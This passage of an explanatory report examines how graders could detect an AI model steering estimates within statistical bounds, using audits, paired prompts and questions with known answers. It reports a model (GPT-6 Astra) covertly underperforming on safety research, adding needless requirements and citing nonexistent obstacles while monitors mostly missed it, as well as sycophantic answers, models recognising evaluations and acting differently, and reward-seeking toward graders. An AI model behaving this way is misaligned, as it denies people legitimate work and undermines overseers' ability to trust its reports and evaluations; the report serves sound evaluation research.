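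Under English law, the test is instead whether the figure was the submitter's genuine opinion. Tom Hayes, a trader convicted in 2015, admitted asking for numbers that helped his trading but said he wanted only numbers within the legitimate range. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a quote was not genuine if it took any account of trading advantage. The Supreme Court quashed the conviction because the jury should have decided whether the quotes were genuine, but it noted that a properly directed jury could have convicted him. A grader who applied this test to an AI model would need evidence of how the model chose its number, which a list of its answers does not provide.

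### Answers that are not independent

The sign test treats 40 answers as 40 independent pieces of evidence, but there may be far fewer. Suppose the answers come from eight randomised trials, with five questions about harm from each. Jointly consistent answers about harm in one trial share the same relative position within their bounds, so all five fall on the same side of the midpoint. If the answers favour the manufacturer in six of the eight trials, the grader counts 30 convenient answers out of 40 and calculates a probability of 0.001. Counting each trial once gives a probability of 0.14.

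Weaker correlations between answers also widen the spread of the count. If every pair of the 40 answers had a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the model tends to reuse one assumption about drugs, the standard deviation of the count would rise from 3.2 to 7. A result of 29 would then be only about 1.3 standard deviations above 20. Grouping the answers by trial accounts for correlation within a trial, but the grader may not know which answers share an assumption.

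Testing for many possible beneficiaries makes false alarms more likely. A grader might check whether the answers favour the model's developer, each of a dozen manufacturers, patients, insurers and several others. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0025. The original result of 29 out of 40, with a probability of 0.0032, would then no longer be significant. Marking the convenient ends beforehand fixes the number of tests, but the grader still has to correct for them.

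### Steering that is rare or slight

A model could steer only the answers that matter most. Suppose it answers 400 questions and steers the ten with the most money at stake, while the other 390 answers split evenly between convenient and inconvenient. The total is 205 convenient answers out of 400, and at least that many would occur by chance about a third of the time. If the grader tests only the ten largest claims, all ten are convenient, which would happen by chance with probability 0.001. If the grader tests the 50 largest, the ten steered answers and half of the other 40 make 30 convenient answers, and the probability of at least that many by chance is 0.10.

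The grader therefore has to know quite precisely which answers matter. This was easier for the LIBOR investigators because most interest rate futures settled on four dates a year. Before the March 2006 date, two Barclays traders wrote to ask for a low quote, and one called the amount at stake unbelievably large. For an AI model, importance might depend on money, publicity or whether a developer will release a product, and each extra definition of importance adds another test. If the model steers only one answer, the grader has a single number inside its range and can't find a pattern by counting.

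Slight steering is also hard to detect. In the headache trial, changing PN from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the verdict, but both values are on the same side of the midpoint, so the sign test gives the same result. A test modelled on Youle's could instead compare the number of answers just above and just below the threshold. Suppose that 32 answers in injury cases lie between 0.48 and 0.52, and 24 of them are below one half. If honest answers were equally likely to fall just above and just below, the chance of 24 or more falling below would be only about 0.4%. That assumption is easier to accept than even odds around the midpoint, because there is little reason for the distribution of honest estimates to change abruptly at a number chosen by the courts.

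This test works only if something keeps the model close to its honest answer. In Youle's model, the risk of detection stops a bank from going further than it needs to. Under bound-based grading, a model loses nothing by going from 0.51 to 1/3, so its answers would not cluster near one half. A training penalty for moving far from the original model might keep some answers close to the threshold, but a grader could not rely on it.

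Manipulators can also learn which patterns a test detects. Abrantes-Metz accepts that cartels may disguise their behaviour but argues that a profitable cartel must affect the market, and that this effect should in principle be detectable. An investigator can compare a cartel's prices with its costs or with prices in another city. Steering is likewise useful only if it changes the model's answers, but the change is relative to the answers the model would have given if nobody's interests had influenced it, and the record does not contain those answers.

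## Changing who benefits and asking again

A grader who can still question the model can ask the same question again with a different beneficiary to find out how the model would have answered if someone else had stood to gain.

For the headache trial, the grader holds two separate conversations with the model, giving the same counts and asking for PN in each. In one, the user says she is the patient's lawyer, who needs a high value, and in the other, the manufacturer's lawyer, who needs a low one. The number of patients the drug harmed is the same in both cases. If the model answers 0.8 to the patient's lawyer and 0.4 to the manufacturer's, the relative positions are 0.7 and 0.1, and the difference is 0.6.

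A single pair proves little, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The grader therefore repeats the comparison on many questions, each about a different trial, and averages the differences. Write t for the true relative position on one question, m for the error the model would make whoever benefited, s for the shift that the change of beneficiary produces, and e₁ and e₂ for chance variation:

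position when a high value is convenient = t + m + s + e₁

position when a low value is convenient = t + m + e₂

difference = s + e₁ − e₂

The true position cancels out, so the grader does not need to know it. The experiment tests whether the answers depend on who benefits, which has no bearing on the truth, rather than whether any answer is true. It is therefore consistent with the proof that no test on the trial's records can catch a false answer inside sharp bounds.

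How the model would have answered the other lawyer is a counterfactual question, but the grader can settle it by asking the model again in a new conversation. The new conversation starts without any memory of the old one, so the grader can test the same model under both conditions, which is impossible with a patient.

The grader can also change whose product caused the injury or, if the user has no stated side, which answer the user hopes for. All other details should stay the same or vary at random. For example, the grader should assign the names of the lawyers and companies at random, so that no name always goes with the same side.

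### How many pairs the experiment needs

The number of pairs depends on how small a shift the grader wants to detect and how much the differences vary. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the shift (its power), the formula is:

pairs = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of the differences / shift)²

The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.25, which a grader would have to check with a small pilot. The last column uses the earlier example of 400 claims of £1 million each, with ranges 0.4 wide.

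| Shift in relative position | Pairs needed | Money moved over 400 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 49 | £16 million |
| 0.05 | 196 | £8 million |
| 0.02 | 1,225 | £3.2 million |
| 0.01 | 4,900 | £1.6 million |

Pairing greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose the grader instead asked the model half the questions as the patient's lawyer and the other half as the manufacturer's, and the answers were spread evenly over their ranges. Differences between the questions would then add to the noise, and detecting a shift of 0.05 would take about 1,050 questions instead of 196.

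Good questions may still be scarce, since each pair should come from a different trial. The grader can make up for this by asking each version several times. Suppose the shift varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.1, and repeated answers to one prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.16. One answer per version gives the standard deviation of 0.25 assumed above. When Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested what drives language models' behaviour in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, they sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. With 30 answers per version, the grader would need only 37 questions to detect a shift of 0.05, but the model would have to give 2,220 answers instead of 392.

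By repeating the question, the grader can also test a single case, which an audit of past answers cannot do. The grader can put one lawsuit to the model 100 times on behalf of each side. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.02, so a shift of 0.1 would be easy to detect.

### Reading the results

The following invented results come from 196 questions about injuries, with one answer to each version.

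| Changed fact | Average position, high value convenient | Average position, low value convenient | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which side's lawyer asks | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.055 to 0.125 |
| Which answer the user hopes for | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.025 to 0.095 |
| Whose product it is (a rival's or the developer's own) | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.01 | −0.025 to 0.045 |

This model is sycophantic. The difference for the developer's product is small, but it does not rule out self-favouring, because the interval extends to 0.045, and a shift that large would move £7.2 million over the 400 claims. A grader who wants to rule out a harmful shift has to decide beforehand what size would be harmful, then collect enough pairs for the whole interval to fall below that size.

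All six averages are well below 0.5, but the differences can't show whether the model habitually answers low or the true values are low. A third version of each question, with no hint of a side, would show which lawyer shifts the model's answers. If its average were 0.30, nearly all of the shift would come from pleasing the patient's lawyer.

The grader can also count verdicts. Suppose that in 21 of the 196 pairs the patient would win only when her own lawyer asks, and in 6 she would win only when the manufacturer's lawyer asks. If the lawyer's identity had no effect, each of these 27 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 21 or more favouring the lawyer who asked would be about 0.3%. Unlike the sign test on past answers, this count includes a change from 0.51 to 0.49.

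### Forensic experts assigned to a side

Psychologists have run this kind of experiment on human experts. In American court records, when opposing experts assessed the same sexual offenders, their scores tended to favour the side that had hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, give two possible reasons. Lawyers may choose experts who already favour their side, or experts may begin to favour a side once it has hired them. Court records cannot separate these two effects, for the same reason that a record of a model's answers cannot separate the effect of who benefits from the effect of the question's subject.

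Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, therefore assigned experts to a side at random. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts had first attended a two-day workshop on the tests, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Weeks later they met a real lawyer and scored the same four files, which they believed were part of a large batch of cases.

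Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. In the largest effect, the two groups' averages were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013) reports that, on the three files with clear effects on a measure of psychopathy, more than a quarter of opposing pairs differed by over six points in the expected direction. A gap that large should occur by chance in only 2% of cases.

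The researchers did not need to know how dangerous the four offenders were. They had to compare different experts, because an expert who had scored a file for the prosecution would remember it when scoring it for the defence. But a grader can give both versions to the same AI model.

Not every expert was biased, and the effect was stronger on the psychopathy measure, which relies more on the expert's judgement, than on a standardised checklist of risk factors. In follow-up surveys, experts knew about this kind of bias in general but often failed to see their own vulnerability to it. If models resemble people in this respect, asking a model whether the user's identity influenced its answer is a poor substitute for the experiment.

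Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe earlier work in which letters from opposing sides produced a bias in one set of experiments but not in another. In their own study, 159 people with training in credibility assessment read about a case of alleged child sexual abuse, supposedly on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. Their ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups. But participants working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the child's statement than those working for the alleged victim's side did.

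A null result on the ratings is weak evidence that they were unbiased, because the sample was too small to reliably detect anything less than a medium-sized effect. The participants, many of them students, also had less at stake than working experts do. The study still gives a reason to compare a model's explanations as well as its numbers. A model could give both lawyers a PN of 0.6 but include the lower bound of 1/3 only in its answer to the manufacturer's lawyer.

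### Paired questions about politics

AI developers already use paired prompts to look for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposing political positions. For example, one might ask a model to defend the Democrats' health policy and the other to defend the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two responses were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

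| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Developers have since replaced these models, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking. It is harder to apply than the headache question because the two political essays ought to differ, so someone has to judge whether they are equally good. Anthropic had a stake in the ranking and used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge, but it also checked the results with OpenAI's GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs. Human judges agreed with each other less often, on 85%.

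Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but did not do what the user asked. Comparing two values of PN requires no such judgement, because they should be equal and the grader only has to subtract them.

The even-handedness score also does not show which side a model favours. A model that wrote better essays for the left on half the topics and for the right on the other half could score as badly as one that always favoured the left. Averaging signed differences in relative position separates these two models, since the first would average about zero. But opposite shifts on different subjects can cancel out in that average, so a grader should also look at the spread of the differences.

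Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own tests found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any earlier OpenAI model. That result is compatible with GPT-5's middling score on Anthropic's test, but the two companies used different measures, and Anthropic accepts that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Steering inside bounds is easier to define because the bounds provide a scale for measuring it.

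### The same code described as safety research

OpenAI used matched tasks to investigate a suspicion that its staff had formed while using GPT-6 Astra for safety research. They had seen the model add unnecessary requirements, abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's researchers took the same code and changed only the variable and function names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. They then scored the work against a hidden list of items, which produced the figures of 10% for safety research and 16% for capabilities research.

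The researchers also recalculated the gap after leaving out runs in which the model had shown its reluctance.

| Runs left out | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also runs whose written reasoning states a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also runs whose reasoning expresses any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which the model neither refused nor wrote down a decision to hold back. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* recounts that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and that in employees' everyday use the model's reasoning stated a decision to silently withhold help in only 0.25% of safety requests. A grader who relies on a model's reasoning could miss steering in the same way, but comparing matched tasks can detect it even when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

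The drop to 0.75 points suggests that ethical doubts caused the rest of the gap, but does not prove it. A task's description affects how often the model expresses doubt, so excluding the runs where it does so removes different kinds of runs from the two sides. If the model has doubts mainly about tasks it would have done badly anyway, removing those runs would narrow the gap even if the doubts had no effect.

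OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits OpenAI's preferred explanation that the model was too cautious. OpenAI also found that one training grader sometimes scored quiet underperformance above both open refusal and complete work, but could not establish that this grader was the cause. The experiment measured the effect of a description but did not establish the model's motive, and a shift in PN would have the same limitation.

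### When the changed fact is relevant

Astra may have had a legitimate reason to treat the two descriptions differently. Some safety research involves training a model to evade monitors, and a model that considers this dangerous could reasonably refuse, provided it does so openly. In that case, the description would have given Astra information about how the work might be used.

A lawyer's identity can also be evidence about the case. Patients' lawyers may accept only promising cases, such as those of patients with the gene that, in an earlier example, made harm from the drug more likely. If a model gives the patient's lawyer a higher PN, the reason may be this selection rather than sycophancy.

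The simplest remedy is to ask about a patient drawn at random from the 600 treated patients with headaches, since no lawyer's choice of client can affect the answer. The grader could also tell the model that a coin toss decided which lawyer would ask, but that would show the model it is being tested.

Wording can change an answer even when it carries no useful information and nobody benefits. Karvonen and colleagues found that Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which didn't change what the code did, the model made the error in 1 of 30. They also warn that an edit may change several things at once, and that some outputs change after trivial rewording for no apparent reason.

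A grader therefore needs control pairs in which the wording changes but the beneficiary stays the same, such as two lawyers with different names who represent the same side. If the answers differ as much within these pairs as within the real ones, the real differences are not evidence of steering. Using several wordings for each beneficiary also prevents one odd phrase from producing the whole result.

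A stricter control keeps the same counts but replaces the injury with a recovery. If the phrase "manufacturer's lawyer" only makes the model cautious, it should lower both answers. If it makes the model sycophantic, it should lower the answer about the injury and raise the one about the recovery.

### A model that recognises the test

A model that usually favours the manufacturer could treat both lawyers equally whenever it detects signs that someone is comparing its answers. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model recognises evaluations than GPT-6 Astra showed. Finding no difference is therefore weaker evidence of impartiality than it would be with a model that cannot tell a test from ordinary use.

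The grader can make the test harder to recognise by taking real users' questions, changing only who benefits, and mixing the two versions into ordinary work at different times. But the model can still disbelieve the prompt's claim about who benefits. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) regard this as a basic weakness of experiments that change only the prompt, and in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* they change the model's beliefs through training instead.

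To test whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards, researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated the difference in how often they used that style. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model that had merely read a lot about one style might use it more, regardless of who rewards it.

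The measure performed well on models with known leanings. When the researchers trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, the gaps on short programming tasks always favoured the authority the model had been trained to please. The average gap was 86 percentage points in a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring, compared with 33 in the original model.

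A grader could adapt this to PN by training two copies of a model, one on the claim that its developer owns the drug's manufacturer and the other on the claim that its developer insures the patients. The grader would then ask both copies the headache question without mentioning the developer. This requires permission to train the model, which an outside grader seldom has. The adapted method would also need its own validation, because a method that works for coding style may not work for numbers inside a range.

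Even this method does not fully solve the problem of recognition. Højmark and colleagues found that, late in training, a model behaved honestly or dishonestly depending largely on which it believed the grader rewarded. If such a model believes that graders reward equal treatment of both lawyers, it may treat them equally only where it expects grading. A developer can look for this by running the comparison at several points in training, since the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on.

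### Shifts that cancel

The experiment detects only interests that the grader varies. For example, to expose the goal of keeping the drug on sale, the grader has to change whether the drug is still on the market or replace the injury with a recovery.

A grader can test several interests with one set of questions by varying each fact independently at random, so that every answer contributes to the estimate for every fact. But testing 20 possible interests, with the same correction for multiple tests as in the audit of past answers, raises the number of pairs needed to detect a shift of 0.05 from 196 to about 370, if the standard deviation stays at 0.25. No list of interests can be complete, and a goal that appears only under an unusual combination of facts could go undetected even in a much larger experiment.

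Some shifts would cancel no matter how many facts the grader changed. A habit of assuming monotonicity lowers every answer in the same way, and a model with the goal of reducing successful injury claims of any kind would give every claimant a low PN. Both shifts are part of m in the experiment's equations. The grader can detect such a constant bias only by using questions whose true answers the grader already knows.

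## Testing on questions whose answers the grader knows

Suppose a model's answers have an average relative position of 0.30 when the question gives no hint of a side. If the true values also average 0.30, the model has no constant bias, but if the true values average 0.50, its answers are too low by a fifth of the range on average. We can't tell these cases apart from the answers alone, because they show only the sum of the true position and the model's error, t + m. Neither paired questions nor consistency checks separate the two terms.

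To measure m, the grader needs anchors, which are questions for which it knows t from another source. It can get them by simulating patients and setting their response types, withholding a study that settles a real question, or asking about a system that anyone can rerun under changed conditions.

### A simulated headache trial

In a simulation, the grader writes a program that chooses the shares of the four response types in an imaginary population and then runs a trial on it. In one such world, the drug harms 44% of patients and protects 24%, while 16% are affected with or without it and 16% are unaffected with or without it. The grader gives the model only the trial totals, which are the same as in the headache trial, and the model returns a value for PNS. The grader repeats this with several hundred worlds and plots each answer against the true PNS. If the model were always right, every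 point would lie on the diagonal.

The plot is easy to misread because a model's answers can correlate strongly with the truth using only the headache rates it can see. If the program treats all mixes of the four types as equally likely, those rates vary from world to world, and the true PNS varies with them. A model that always answers with the midpoint of the range would then have a correlation of 0.91 with the truth. A model that always assumes monotonicity would have a correlation of 0.87, even though on average it reports only half the true share of harmed patients.

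Plotting relative positions removes most of this effect, and comparing worlds with the same headache rates removes all of it. In those worlds the model gets the same prompt whether the drug harms 20% of patients or 60%, so its answers can vary with the truth only by chance. The points form a flat band, and the grader learns only its height. If the model's answers average 28% harmed, they may or may not be too low, depending on how the grader built the worlds.

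| Worlds with headache rates of 60% and 40% | Average true share harmed | Model's apparent bias |
|---|---|---|
| All mixes equally likely | 40% | 12 points too low |
| Each patient's two outcomes independent | 36% | 8 points too low |
| Drug seldom protects anyone (the second analyst's prior) | 28% | none |
| Drug protects nobody | 20% | 8 points too high |

The test therefore compares the model's prior with the grader's. Training the model on worlds from the first row would teach it to answer 40%, which is right on average only if real drugs resemble those worlds.

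The grader can make the test more informative by telling the model how the program chose the worlds. If the grader states in the prompt that all mixes are equally likely, the best estimate works out to 40%. A model that still answers 28% is relying on habit instead of the stated assumption, which is a fault regardless of what real drugs are like. The result does not show what the model should answer when no assumption is stated.

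### Questions that a withheld study settles

With real cases, the grader no longer sets the true answer. In the lawsuit over Mr A's death, the trial data alone allowed any PN from 0 to 1 for a man who had chosen the drug himself, and adding the outside records narrowed it to exactly 1. A grader with both sources can show the model only the trial data, ask for PN, and compare the answer with 1.

The vaccine example works the same way. The trial put PNS between 0.05 and 0.52, and the records narrowed it to between 0.33 and 0.41. The truth therefore lies between 60% and 77% of the way up the trial's range. If a model given only the trial data answered 0.1, its answer would be too low by about half the range or more.

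Both examples use invented numbers, and real anchors of this kind are scarce. If the true positions are spread evenly and a model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.16, detecting a constant bias of a twentieth of the range takes about 340 questions, each with its own withheld study. The questions are also unusual, because outside records narrow the range only where people's choices are related to how they respond. The withheld study must be unpublished or very recent, or the model may have read the result in training.

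A patient who takes the drug on randomly chosen days for several months can also supply an anchor, but only if she has a headache on every day with the drug and on no day without it. Otherwise PN for any one day is still a range, as with Pearl's repeated headaches.

### How long the work would have taken without AI

The best-documented experimental test of confident counterfactual estimates examined people's judgements rather than a model's. Software developers who use AI often estimate how much longer the same work would have taken without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested such estimates. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated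 coin toss then determined whether they could use AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

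For a task that took two hours with AI, the developers' later estimate implies it would have taken 2.5 hours without it, while the measured result implies about 1.7 hours. The developers had worked under both conditions and still got the direction of AI's effect wrong. All four groups of estimates were wrong in the same direction, so averaging them would not have helped, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

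The experiment answered a narrower question than the developers did. Nobody did the same task twice, so it measured the average effect of AI, not how long any particular task would have taken. A headache trial also measures an average effect, which the grader already knows. An ordinary experiment can therefore be used to check estimates of averages, but checking an estimate of PN requires a combination of sources like the one in Mr A's case.

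The 19% figure describes tools from early 2025 and is now out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) gives that figure's 95% interval as 2% to 39% more time. It also reports a second experiment with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more).

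METR considers the new data unreliable because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The true speed-up is probably larger than measured. As people come to depend on a technology, fewer will work without it, so this kind of anchor becomes harder to obtain as the question becomes more important.

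People's estimates have grown. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI added to the value of their work. By October, Anthropic employees using its best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but this is not a measure of employee productivity and cannot confirm or refute the figure of 12. The 2025 experiment is the only one METR knows of that compared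 a survey with a measurement on the same people, so it is unclear whether the gap of about 40 percentage points has shrunk.

In November 2025, Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the work in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, and the estimates implied an average time saving of 80%. Rewording the prompt barely changed the estimates, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.93 across wordings. Anthropic then compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates for 1,000 software tasks with the recorded times. The rank correlation was 0.44, against 0.50 for estimates by developers who knew the projects. Claude overestimated the time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones, and more than half of its estimates were too long.

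Claude's answers stayed stable when the prompts were reworded, so only comparison with the recorded times revealed these errors. Overestimating how long tasks take without AI exaggerates the time Claude saves, which benefits its developer. But a forecaster with little information would also produce estimates that cluster towards the middle, and Claude had seen only each task's title and description. Showing it ten tasks with their real times did not clearly help, since one measure of correlation rose slightly and the other fell.

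METR (2026) tried a similar method on 5,305 coding transcripts from seven of its staff. A model's estimates implied that AI made the work 1.5 to 13 times faster, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

### Counterfactuals that anyone can run

A grader can check what an AI model would have done with a different prompt by changing the prompt and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to produce questions with known answers. An investigating model finds an unexpected behaviour, proposes edits to the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the rate changes by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changes by at most 15. Each investigation costs a dollar or two, so a grader can afford thousands.

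Models choose their words partly at random, so even these answers can be ranges. In the earlier Gemma example, renaming a function's two inputs cut the errors from 26 in 30 responses to 1 in 30. If those rates are exact, the probability that the original names were necessary for any one of the errors is between 0.96 and 1. If the edit had only cut the errors from 18 (60%) to 12 (40%), the range would have been 1/3 to 1, as in the headache trial. Reusing the same random numbers in both runs gives a single answer, but a program that turns random numbers into words differently could give a different one.

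Karvonen and colleagues used these anchors to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits no better with the tools than from the transcript alone. Training models on the results of such experiments did improve their predictions of how edits would change their own behaviour, including on prompts from a new source. A different model trained on the same data predicted those changes just as well, so there was no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own answers.

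### How accurately models answer known counterfactuals

Computer programs also supply anchors, because their rules determine what would have happened. The tests in *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) hide one of a program's inputs. For a simple example, suppose a program multiplies x by a hidden whole number from 1 to 5, divides by 4 and returns the remainder. It returned 2 when x was 2, so the hidden number is 1, 3 or 5. If x had been 1, it would have returned 1 or 3. The correct answer is both values, which form the identified set.

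OpenAI's o4-mini gave exactly the right set in 42% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of program, and Claude 4 Sonnet in 47% to 61%. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect on the same programs when given the hidden input. They had difficulty working backwards from the result to the inputs that could have produced it. Some models assumed a value for the hidden input, which is also how a model arrives at a single value of PN.

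In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) alter existing problems in mathematics, code and logic. They translate a problem into code if necessary, change a value or add a step, and run the code to get the new answer. Models from the GPT, Llama and Phi families were less accurate on the altered problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals.

Newer models score much higher on some tests, but the scores can be misleading. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, examined CLadder, a widely used program that generates yes-or-no questions about causes. GPT-5.5 with reasoning answered 94.7% correctly, but a simple statistical classifier reached 87% using features such as question length and which of two numbers was larger. When the researchers removed probabilities needed to calculate the answer, language models still scored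 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about zero.

The same researchers then tried CounterBench, a similar set of questions from another source. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the 50% expected from guessing. They think the models had learned CLadder's patterns from copies published online. That is plausible but incomplete, because the simple classifier, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. If the models had learned the same shortcuts, they should have beaten chance too. The prompt also limited the models to one-word answers, which may have lowered their scores, although they did no better with reasoning switched on.

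| Test | Result | Does it describe current models? |
|---|---|---|
| Executable Counterfactuals | 42% to 90% for o4-mini, 47% to 61% for Claude 4 Sonnet | No, newer models have superseded both |
| RE-IMAGINE | Lower accuracy on altered problems | No, the models date from 2025 or earlier |
| CLadder | 94.7% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning | Nearly, but shortcuts may inflate the score |
| CounterBench | 52.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | Nearly, but only for one-word answers |

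GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in these tests, is older than GPT-6 Astra and its successors. A grader who builds anchors can still follow two of Clarke and colleagues' suggestions by keeping the generating program secret and comparing every model with a simple classifier.

Even a perfect score on these tests would provide little evidence about constant bias, because the questions supply enough rules or probabilities to determine the answer, or the full set of possible answers. A model could compute all these answers correctly and still assume that the drug protects nobody whenever it is asked for a single value of PN.

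### Asking several models

A grader without anchors might ask several models and trust them when they agree. Suppose five models read the medical files of 1,000 treated patients with headaches and answer yes or no to whether the drug caused each patient's headache. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without further assumptions the answers give no information about the true share of yes cases, which here is PN. The answers may be unrelated to the truth, in which case the same set of answers is equally likely whether the drug caused none of the headaches or all of them.

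Even unanimous answers don't help, because the models may share a tendency to answer a certain way. It also doesn't help to assume that the models answer yes at least as often when the true answer is yes as when it is no, because the two rates could be equal. Any interval that is guaranteed to contain the true share 95% of the time, however the models' errors arise, must run from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of samples.

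Calibration on cases with known answers supplies the missing information. Suppose the panel's majority says yes in at least a share a of the cases where the drug was the cause, and no in at least a share b of the cases where it was not. If the majority says yes for a share w of all patients, then:

max{0, (w + b − 1)/b} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, w/a}

With w = 0.6, a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, PN lies between 0.56 and 0.75, and the average patient wins her case. In an application to toxic comments, Chen and colleagues found that calibrating three models separately gave a range about half as wide as counting their votes did.

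The proof about the headache trial still applies to the formula. A panel that knows only the trial's totals cannot tell harmed patients from those affected either way, so it says yes equally often for both groups. Its a and b then add up to at most 1, and the formula gives a range from 0 to 1. The sum can exceed 1 only if the files contain something that distinguishes the two groups, such as a relevant gene.

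The values of a and b must also hold for the patients in question. If b is really 0.75 instead of 0.9, the lower bound drops from 0.56 to 0.47, and the bounds no longer determine the verdict.

### From known questions to unknowable ones

Every anchor depends on the assumption that a model errs on unknowable questions in the same way as on known ones. The proof about sharp bounds shows that researchers cannot check this directly, because measuring the error on an unknowable question would require its true answer. They can only observe how well results carry over from one set of known questions to another.

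The evidence is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved models' explanations of their answers by 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but by only 2 points on more general questions. The tools that failed in their test had earlier helped investigators find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into models. Vashishtha and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a stronger one's reasoning, which raised its score from 14% to 59% on familiar kinds of program but lowered it from 3.3% to 2.1% on programs with an unfamiliar kind of loop. Reinforcement learning worked better on the unfamiliar programs, but the score still reached only 8.1%.

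Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, report more encouraging results. They had language models build simulators of causal systems one variable at a time, giving the variables meaningless names, and then trained models on questions whose answers the simulators could compute. The training also improved the models' answers about medical systems and on tests that other researchers had built.

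All these results concern skills, and a constant bias may behave differently. A model can habitually assume that drugs protect nobody without understanding the new question it is asked, so the habit might carry over more easily than a skill does. This is a reason to be hopeful about anchors, though not yet evidence.

A model that recognises an anchor as a test could also answer it differently from a real question. Simulated trials tend to have round totals and imaginary drugs, and nobody's money depends on them. The earlier findings about GPT-6.2 Astra and about models trained on contrasting beliefs make this a real possibility, but neither involved numbers inside a range, so the size of the effect here is unknown. Developers have used tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether it has recognised a test without saying so, but tools of this kind did not help Karvonen and colleagues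 when they could check the answers.

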